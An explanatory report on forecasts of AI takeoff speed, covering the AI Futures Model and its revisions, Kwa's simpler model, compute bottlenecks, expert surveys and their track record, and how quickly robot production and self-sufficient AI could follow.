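In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added company revenue and coding speed-up as alternative bases for its forecasts, and its forecasters now give the most weight to speed-up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated that AI was making coders at AI companies twice as fast. He also estimated that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus 1, doubles every five months, and that coders will be 20 times as fast at the Automated Coder milestone. The gain would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

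The evidence on how much AI currently speeds up work is poor. In Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, the estimated speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

A deeper objection, from a reader of the August update, was that a company without programmers produces nothing unless AI can work alone, however much AI speeds programmers up. The reply was that AI is gradually taking over more of the work, so speed-up is a reasonable proxy for how close AI is to doing all of it. That seems plausible for writing code, but it is less clear for deciding what the code should do, which managers might find hard to hand over to AI even after very large gains in speed.

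### Automating research taste

In the model's second stage, AI goes from automating coding to matching the best human researcher in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The forecasters call the result a superhuman AI researcher, because it makes human AI researchers obsolete. The stage is short if AI already has good taste when it automates coding, if its taste improves quickly, and if faster coding speeds up research a lot.

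Even unlimited coding labour would speed up AI research only about 15-fold in the model, Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview recorded before the August update. A company that could write any program instantly would still have to wait for its chips to run the experiments. Better taste in choosing experiments helps, because a researcher who chooses five times as well gets five times as much from the same chips.

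Lifland therefore expects research taste to drive any very fast takeoff. The condition for this involves two quantities:

- *M* measures how much better taste gets. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency multiplies research effort by 10<sup>M</sup>.
- *β* measures how much harder ideas get to find. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency requires cumulative research effort to grow by a factor of 10<sup>β</sup>.

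If *M* is greater than *β*, better taste alone makes progress accelerate. The ratio *M*/*β* plays the same role as *r* in the simple formula.

The forecasters fit *β* to the history of AI since the early or mid-2010s. For *M*, they asked people at AI companies and elsewhere how much more valuable the best researcher's experiments are than the median researcher's. Lifland currently estimates that they are four times as valuable. The forecasters then estimated how fast AI will cross that range, based on how fast it has crossed the human range at other tasks. Their takeoff forecast therefore relies on the crossing times described earlier, which are biased towards tasks with clear scores. It may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good one, and if that makes taste harder to train, *M* is too high.

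Some direct evidence supports the other side. Lifland's estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves rose by about a tenth because of preliminary results from P-Zero Research, the group that found Opus 5 matching human experts on checkable tests of taste.

### From automated research to superintelligence

In the third stage, AI does all AI research and improves until it approaches the limits of intelligence. The simulations range from a takeoff lasting months to one in which progress slows and AI reaches superintelligence only after the company has added many more chips.

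With the median settings of December 2025, each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the last if only taste were improving. The doublings got shorter in 38 percent of simulations. In the forecast published with *AI 2027* eight months earlier, each doubling took about 30 percent less time than the last. The table converts both results into values of *r* and lists them with the other estimates, again assuming that the first doubling takes six months.

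| Estimate | *r* | Ten doublings, chips fixed |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | About 2 | About 20 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | About 1.2 | 38 months |
| Tadepalli, efficiency only | 1.07 | 4 years |
| AI Futures Model, taste only | About 0.8 | 13 years |

In less than a year, the same group thus went from projecting a clear explosion to projecting none in its median case. Most of the change came from the new method of estimating how quickly taste improves, so the projection depends heavily on a skill that hardly anyone had measured.

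Takeoff in the newer model is still much faster than the last row implies, because the company keeps buying chips and automated coding also contributes. With Lifland's settings, the AI Futures Project model gave a 26 percent chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43 percent chance within three. Lifland's own probabilities in December 2025 were 30 percent and 60 percent. He raised the three-year figure so much because the model leaves out the possibility that AI also speeds up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. AI companies with vast amounts of AI labour could also move to research that needs fewer experiments.

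In the interview, Lifland gives a median of two years for the same interval and says his 80th percentile is probably about ten years. He also warns against calculating the interval by subtracting one median date from another. His median dates for the Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 15 months. Both distributions have long tails of late dates, which widen the gap between the median dates.

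In the model, takeoffs that start earlier tend to be shorter. Among simulations in which AI automated coding to a high standard in 2027, 35 percent had doublings that shortened at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* forecast, compared with 17 percent of all simulations. This is partly because the same settings make AI more useful to researchers both before and after it automates coding. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is real, because late takeoffs might be short too. If automation comes late, companies will have accumulated huge numbers of chips, and the first AI to automate coding may use them so inefficiently that there is a lot left to improve.

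### The correction for retraining

A new algorithm usually improves AI only after developers have trained a model with it. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model left out this training time. The omission mattered most for the fastest takeoffs. At *r* = 2, the tenth doubling in the simple formula takes eight days, but a frontier training run takes months.

The August version explicitly simulates the leading company's training runs. This made takeoff somewhat slower with both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's settings and reduced the chance of a very fast one. In 2025, Eth and Davidson had already identified retraining as a possible bottleneck, but they thought developers could get around it. For example, a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs. That would leave less of the gain for making the next model more capable, so retraining would still cause some delay,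 though less than before.

A reader of the August update quoted Kokotajlo's new figures from the AI Futures Project website. With coding speed-up as the guide, the median date was October 2027 for the Automated Coder and November 2028 for the superhuman AI researcher. The superhuman AI researcher had a 10 percent chance of arriving by April 2027 and a 10 percent chance of arriving after September 2036. On another page of the site, which probably shows a single run with central settings, the two milestones were only seven months apart.

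Kokotajlo's overall median for top-expert-dominating AI was November 2028, a month before his overall median for the superhuman AI researcher. This order is puzzling, because an AI that matches the best experts at virtually everything should also match them at AI research. Whatever the reason, a one-month difference between these medians is too small to be meaningful.

### A model with eight parameters

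Thomas Kwa of METR found the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, too complicated. His main complaint was that changing one parameter could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026 he published a simpler version with eight parameters in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

The parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. If each doubling takes 10 percent less progress than the one before, the time horizon becomes infinite after ten times as much progress as the first doubling took, but if every doubling takes the same amount, it never does. A small change in the parameter can therefore move the forecast by decades, and Kwa doubts that anyone can define time horizons well enough to determine the parameter's value. The AI Futures Project gave much the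 same reason for adding its new guides in August.

Kwa's model leaves out time horizons and uses the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, *f*. This share grows as software becomes more efficient and companies add chips, but it never reaches 100 percent. People do the rest, and AI's part takes almost no time, so labour becomes 1/(1 − *f*) times as productive. The gain is twofold when AI does half the tasks, tenfold at 90 percent and a hundredfold at 99 percent. Tadepalli's ceiling at 90 percent is about 370, so two forecasters who agree on how much AI can do could still disagree more than thirtyfold about the effect. Most of the difference comes from whether a research team can make up for work that people do slowly by doing more of the work that AI does quickly.

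Kwa made deliberately cautious assumptions. His model includes no separate improvement in research taste, and progress cannot accelerate unless chips or staff grow faster. Even so, AI does more than 99 percent of AI research tasks in 2032 in his median case, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035 in most runs. This is good evidence that fast progress doesn't require an explosion in the strict sense, though it does depend on chips, which grow 2.6-fold a year in the model until 2029 and more slowly after that.

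Kwa's dates can't be compared directly with Lifland's probabilities, because Kwa's simpler model covers how AI comes to automate research but not what superhuman researchers do afterwards. Kwa notes that takeoff could be faster than the model implies if those researchers' research taste made AI development far more efficient.

### Whether experiments hold everything up

The main argument against a software explosion is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. A company with a million automated researchers and the same data centres as before could run about as many experiments as it does now. Running those researchers would also use chips otherwise available for experiments. If a shortage of chips limits automated research, AI might stay near human level until factories make enough of them.

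The problem is more serious the harder it is to replace experiments with extra thinking. Economists measure this with a parameter that equals 1 when labour and computing are fully interchangeable. At 0, each percent of extra labour always adds the same percentage to output. Below 0, extra labour can raise output only up to a limit set by the amount of computing. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is −0.15. If labour and computing counted equally at the start, unlimited labour on fixed chips could speed up research at most about a hundredfold at that value. At −2, the limit would be 1.4-fold.

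Kwa uses 0, which sets no limit but still makes computing important. Across his range of assumptions, a thousand times as much labour with the same chips would speed up research only 2 to 11 times. If AI did all the labour in his equation, *r* would exceed 1 only if his exponent for labour and his figure for how quickly ideas get harder to find were both near the most favourable ends of their ranges. So without better research taste, Kwa's numbers mostly rule out a software explosion.

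Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily labour can substitute for computing in AI research, using data on research computing and wages at four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In their main analysis, the two were strong substitutes, which would allow AI to keep improving itself without a computing bottleneck.

The result depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of a given size on the same chips. But if researchers learn only from experiments as large as the latest models, each experiment grows with the models, and the company can't run more of them than before. Whitfill and Wu find that computing may remain a bottleneck in this case. They also note that data on research computing and wages were limited. And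 no firm in the period they studied had a thousand times more labour per chip than its rivals, so the data are weak evidence about conditions after automation.

Those who expect a fast takeoff reply that small experiments often show what will work in large models, and that superhuman researchers would be better at drawing such conclusions and would waste fewer experiments. This reply is strong if the best human researchers get several times as much from each experiment as ordinary ones, as the surveys suggest, because AI would then have a lot of room to do better still. It fails if the results of large training runs are hard to predict even for a superhuman researcher.

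Tadepalli's 49 percent doesn't settle the dispute, because he considers only the chips that run AI researchers. A shortage of chips for experiments or training would make acceleration less likely than in his simulations.

### Which assumptions make the passage short

These models are most useful for working out what someone must believe to expect a takeoff of a particular length. If 28 doublings separate the best human from superintelligence and the first takes a month, *r* = 1.2 gives a takeoff of about nine months with no new chips. If *r* = 0.7 and the first doubling would take six months with fixed chips, takeoff lasts about nine years, even if chips grow 2.5-fold a year. Both sets of assumptions are within the range of current estimates. Someone who expects takeoff to last decades must assume both a low *r* and a long slowdown in chip production, or some obstacle that the models leave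 out.

These models are much less useful for deciding which assumptions are true. Only some of the values in the AI Futures Model come from data. Kwa calls his own ranges educated guesses and put about 15 hours into the work. He could not realistically test the model against the past, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. Kokotajlo considers the AI Futures Model the best one available, but trusts it less to predict how fast takeoff will be than when it will begin.

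The forecasters also adjust by hand for factors their model leaves out. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the August forecast, worried that the model omitted both faster chip production and delays nobody had thought of. He capped the time from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI at two, five or ten years in three quarters of his simulations, and set a minimum of six months in a quarter of them. These precautions are sensible, but some of the shortest and longest takeoffs in his forecast reflect limits he chose.

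One reader of Davidson and Houlden worried that people would mistake the formal presentation of such estimates for evidence. The *AI 2027* forecast supports this worry. Its model of when AI would automate coding assumed that doubling the speed of research would permanently double the rate of progress, which ignores that ideas get harder to find. Its creators realised this only after publication.

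All of these models are also mainly about AI research. The AI Futures Project describes the part of its model that goes from skill at AI research to skill at everything else as very rough. If skill at law or medicine needed data that better algorithms could not replace, a company's AI could become far better than any human at improving software while staying near human level in those fields. Takeoff would then be shorter in AI research than elsewhere.

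Better measurements of how fast software efficiency is improving could narrow the disagreement, since existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. Progress never accelerated in the fifth of Tadepalli's simulations with the slowest improvement, but it did in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Learning this rate would remove 45 percent of his uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together.

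## What experts forecast, and how their forecasts have fared

Researchers asked AI experts about the step from human-level AI to superintelligence well before anyone built detailed models of it. Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). They defined human-level AI as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked how likely AI was to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of reaching human level, and within 30 years. The median answers were 10 percent and 75 percent.

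| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Even chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% | about 22 years |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% | about 9 years |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% | about 26 years |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% | 30 years |
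| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% | about 15 years |

The figures in the last column are calculations rather than anyone's stated forecasts. They come from treating each pair of medians as one person's forecast and assuming that, after the second year, superintelligence has the same chance of arriving each year if it has not already arrived.

The overall result depends heavily on people who attended conferences on general AI and were committed to building it, since they supplied 72 of the 170 replies and expected a much shorter gap than the most-cited researchers did. People who thought the idea confused may also have declined to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether skeptics were underrepresented. The survey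 was meant to find out what experts thought, and Müller and Bostrom did not present its results as well-founded predictions.

Their starting point, AI that matches a typical worker, was also low. Such AI still has to pass the best worker before it can greatly surpass everybody, so the gap they asked about includes much of the human range.

### Ten percent, three times over

Katja Grace and her colleagues put similar questions to people who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) compares the answers from three surveys. The surveys used a much higher starting point, at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives median answers, with the number of respondents in brackets.

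| After that point | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |

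Grace and her colleagues also asked respondents about the argument that AI could cause an intelligence explosion by doing nearly all research, making technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave about even odds that it was broadly correct.

Answers varied widely around the medians. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, the middle half of answers ranged from 1 to 25 percent for vastly superhuman AI within two years, and from 5 to 50 percent for explosive progress. Respondents thought explosive progress more likely than vastly superhuman AI. The two answers are compatible if huge numbers of AI workers could transform technology without any one of them being far better than a person.

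Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the median date for AI that outperforms people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The answers about what would happen after that did not change. Müller and Bostrom had got the same 10 percent for a takeoff starting from much less capable AI. This suggests that many respondents were expressing a general sense that a very fast takeoff is unlikely, rather than estimating how far AI would still have to go. Respondents may instead have thought that recent progress was evidence only about when parity would come, but that would not explain the match with Müller and Bostrom's result.

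### The effect of wording

In 2023, respondents asked to name the year by which AI would have a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task gave a combined answer 17 years away. For those asked to give probabilities for fixed years, the combined answer was 34 years away. The questions about the step beyond human level all used fixed periods, of 2 and 30 years. If fixed periods also lengthen these forecasts, respondents would have forecast a shorter gap if asked to name a number of years.

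Grace and colleagues found an even larger gap when they asked about occupations (2116) instead of tasks (2047). Sarma and colleagues take the later date to include the time employers need to adopt AI, but Grace and colleagues told respondents in both versions to "think feasibility, not adoption". The gap is therefore poor evidence that AI researchers expect employers to adopt AI slowly, although some respondents may have ignored the instruction.

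In a newer panel, many experts still expected parity to be far off. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Here AGI means AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The panel answered in April and May 2026. Three months later, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for top-expert-dominating AI, a comparable milestone, was November 2028.

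### How forecasts have scored

Nobody can yet score forecasts about the step beyond human level, since it has not happened across all cognitive work. Researchers can score shorter-term forecasts by the same kinds of people. Todd (2026) did this for roughly the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that superforecasters and the public had expected far too little progress. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, events that the leaders expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

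| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 |
| 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030 | Experts, late 2025 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| 3.4-hour software tasks at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Experts, spring 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| $90 billion in yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
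| AI helps with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |

The programming result, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, is less dramatic than it looks because the test had only 15 problems at the time, so 33 percent meant five problems. The mathematics result is the most striking in the table. More than a thousand published AI researchers took part in that survey, and their median forecast was about 28 years too late for an event less than two years away. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

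He gives two reasons for his errors. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he did not know whether this would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. If a score doubles from 2 to 4 percent in one period, the same rate of progress should take it from 10 to 20 percent in a later one, but he had been expecting closer to 12 percent.

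These misses are not independent, because most of them come from the faster progress since 2024. Anyone who bet on the old trend would have got many related questions wrong. Which group of forecasters expects faster progress can also change. In spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks at 80 percent success in 2028, while experts expected it in 2030.

Short-term accuracy has also done little to show whose long-term view is right. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. In *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025), 421 people predicted AI progress for the coming year. Epoch AI later found that respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it by then, but the difference was not statistically significant.

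### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most forecasts because it describes events month by month. In April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarised the forecast as AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75 percent, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Some of the scenario's predictions were too cautious. *AI 2027* has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Other predictions had not come true, as AI was less important to the public than the forecasters expected and China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort.

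A pace of 70 to 90 percent is a very good result for a scenario that many readers dismissed as science fiction, but the forecasters graded themselves, chose the measures, and dropped some older predictions from the comparison. More importantly for the length of takeoff, the grade covers only the period before AI automates coding. The scenario's predicted jump from human level to superintelligence in well under a year is still ahead, and accuracy over the first 16 months doesn't guarantee accuracy over the next 16.

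### The moving date of the Automated Coder

The same forecasters have changed their dates several times. In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model with one that put full automation of coding three to five years later, mainly because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gives the new model's central dates as May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence.

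The personal forecasts then moved in the other direction. *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) gives the figures for April 2026. Kokotajlo got the August date by using coding speed-up as his guide.

| Median date for the Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
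| August 2026 | October 2027 | |

In April, AI Futures Project attributed the change to rapid growth in METR's time horizons and in the use of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

The largest revision came in November, when Lifland moved his median forecast for a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, from about 2030 to 2027. He did so mainly because of one report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that the capability scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the part of this acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of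 the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, AI's effect on research speed had been among the measures furthest behind the scenario.

METR's staff had not expected so much acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, as Mowshowitz notes. Outsiders cannot fully check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with its best internal model. If that were true of all the work that matters, progress should have sped up by much more than 1.9 times. Either the staff overestimated the benefit, or something other than their work, such as waiting for experiments, limits progress.

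All the forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that simply extrapolating the acceleration gives superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of the superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks the companies' earlier statements should have changed people's minds months before METR's report did.

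A median forecast can move by three years in three months, so a single date conveys far too much confidence. The December revision was made in good faith with a more careful model, but it now seems to have moved the forecast in the wrong direction. These forecasts still have some value, because a forecaster who ignored the evidence behind these changes would do worse.

### From early arrival to a short takeoff

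People who underestimated progress up to human level may also be underestimating progress beyond it, depending on why they were wrong.

If AI reaches human parity earlier than forecast, the takeoff from parity to superintelligence could be shorter or longer than forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects parity in ten years and superintelligence five years later, but parity arrives after only five. If AI is improving twice as fast as she thought, takeoff should last two and a half years, half as long as she forecast. If AI is improving at the speed she expected and parity took less capability than she thought, superintelligence is still 15 years from her starting date, so takeoff lasts ten years, twice as long as she forecast.

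Forecasters seem to have made both mistakes. Progress since 2024 has been faster than they expected. Todd's error about mathematics came partly from overestimating the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Only underestimating speed is a reason to expect a shorter takeoff, and only if the faster pace continues above the human level. A shortage of human examples could slow AI progress there, while AI's growing role in AI research could speed it up.

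Most of the forecasters Todd scored correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, grants that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been correct, but asks where the growth and the job losses are. A forecaster who now halves every estimate to correct for past pessimism about test scores would also be applying that correction to the economy, where forecasters have not made the same mistake.

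## How fast the physical world can follow

AI developers can copy a model in minutes, but somebody has to build each robot from metal, motors and chips. AI could therefore match people at all cognitive work and still depend on them to mine copper, repair power lines and unload trucks. AI would be self-sufficient only if, after a plague killed everyone, it could keep its power plants running, dig up quartz, turn it into chips and expand.

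In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed this milestone in January because she found it unproductive to argue about whether AGI already exists. She thought AI could plausibly reach it within five to ten years.

### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR later debated the forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. He also sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

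Lee's main reason is that machines take longer to spread than he expects, even when they work. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's wheeled delivery robots, which carry people's lunch at four miles an hour. They seemed so useful that he wrote an article suggesting they would soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he doesn't think the hardware needed a breakthrough, and he suspects that repairs, maintenance staff and thin profits slowed the company's growth.

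Delivering lunch is a low-value job, so this example may be weak evidence about a robot that could do any manual work. The interviewer, Clara Collier, similarly said that the incentive to automate a chip plant is much stronger.

### Hands, repairs and know-how

Today's humanoid robots are not very useful, and Cotra suspects that their software is a bigger problem than their hardware. If she is right, better AI would make many existing robots useful without new hardware. Lee thinks the hardware is inadequate too. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up an object without crushing it takes exactly the right force, which human hands judge using many touch sensors. Collier summarised an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that robots lack the sensors to collect training data for such skills. Others reply that different sensors can compensate, as lidar and radar do for cars whose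 cameras are worse than human eyes.

One way to separate the limits of a robot's body from those of its brain is to let a person control the machine. Binder notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that surgeons have operated through machines. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two stiff fingers and no sense of touch. So a good brain can do a lot with a poor hand. But remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present, so these cases don't show that such machines could compete with people on an ordinary building site.

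Robot hands are also improving. AgiLink, a spin-off of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, has made over 15,000 dexterous hands, and one of its new models has touch sensors over its whole surface, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026). Lee grants that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines for them, for example with bigger knobs.

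Binder worries more about reliability. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. He calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. It would save about $5,000 a week, so a weekly $5,000 repair would cancel the gain. AgiBot told Global Times that building a prototype, designing a robot for mass production and organising long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

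Lee adds that for most jobs, a simpler machine bolted to the floor can already do 90 percent of the task if a person carries the parts to it. So he expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and keep hiring people for the rest. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining work. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing around the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of text, and she thinks physical skills will follow a similar pattern.

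The two also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of specialists would take with them their knowledge of which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on these jobs before then because it is profitable, and that more capable AI will work out unfamiliar jobs by reading, experimenting and doing them badly at first. Her first answer is strongest for chip plants, where demand is enormous, and weaker for the thousands of small suppliers they depend on.

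### People with earpieces, and machines that grow

AI would need fewer robots if people carried out its instructions. Cotra asked about a society in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and AI tells them what to do, so they need no specialist training. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people would refuse.

Cotra suggests that thousands of people might be enough to work alongside millions of robots, while Lee thinks it would take tens of millions because the work is spread over so many places. If a robot can do 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there for the last 1 percent, and the same applies to telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how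 the number of people changes, which would show progress long before it reached zero.

AI might also reach self-sufficiency without humanoid robots. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Living things can multiply quickly. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, floating duckweed can double its mass in under 48 hours, and one species of bacterium doubles in less than ten minutes. But no organism makes computer chips. Lee compares the problem to building an artificial bird. Engineers have made aircraft that outperform birds in some ways, but they are nowhere near building one that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. He thinks a technology with the self-repair of living tissue might take decades to develop. The possibility of such machines makes very early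 dates for self-sufficiency hard to rule out, but there is no trend from which to estimate when they might arrive.

### What companies are building now

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. For 2026, TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports 19,100 shipments in the first half and a projection of 60,000 for the full year. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports over 22,000 in the first half and projects over 50,000 for the year. Shipments for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

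Most of the latest growth in humanoid robots came from those that greet, guide or entertain visitors in theme parks, shops and other public places. Factories and warehouses were still mostly running trials. The growth therefore shows that companies can make the robots in larger numbers, but gives little evidence about whether the robots can replace manual workers.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 by March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. It had roughly 3,000 cars at the end of 2025. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, puts the fleet at about 4,000 in October 2026 and says the company aims to reach 8,000 by the end of the year.

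| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots made or shipped per year | 16,000 in 2025 | 50,000 to 60,000 projected for 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Waymo's weekly rides | 50,000 in May 2024 | 500,000 in March 2026 | Under 7 months |
| Waymo's cars | 3,000 in December 2025 | 4,000 in October 2026 | About 2 years |

Waymo gained many of its rides by using each car more, and that can't continue for long. At about 170 rides per car per week, it would need some 1.5 million cars to match the 13.5 billion trips Uber completed in 2025. There is still some room to use each car more. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. Waymo also faces official resistance. Federal agencies have investigated how its cars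 behave around school buses, and San Francisco officials worry about stranded cars that police or firefighters have to move.

New factories add their own delay. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and more than two years in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months.

The time needed to build AI's own infrastructure varies even more. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI fitted out a large data centre in Memphis in 122 days, but it started with an existing factory building. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, began work on its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. The newest American nuclear reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, took more than ten years to build, though solar farms are much quicker.

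### Doubling every year

Suppose companies make 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and output then doubles every year.

| Year | Robots made that year |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 50,000 |
| 2030 | 800,000 |
| 2034 | 12.8 million |
| 2037 | 102 million |
| 2038 | 205 million |
| 2039 | 410 million |

Output passes 100 million after 11 years. If it kept doubling every six months, it would reach that level in 2032. Forecasters expect slower growth. TechNode reports a projection of 500,000 shipments in 2030, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts slightly more. At that pace, output would double about every 16 months and reach 100 million around 2040.

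Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a robot that can do everything a person can to between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired ones. That is close to the 11 years in the table, so Cotra and Lee need not disagree much about how fast factories can expand. Cotra thinks the expansion could start soon because better AI could make today's robots useful, while Lee thinks it can start only when somebody has built a robot body good enough to copy. He compares guessing that date to guessing when Waymo's software would go from handling 99 percent of situations to 99.99 percent.

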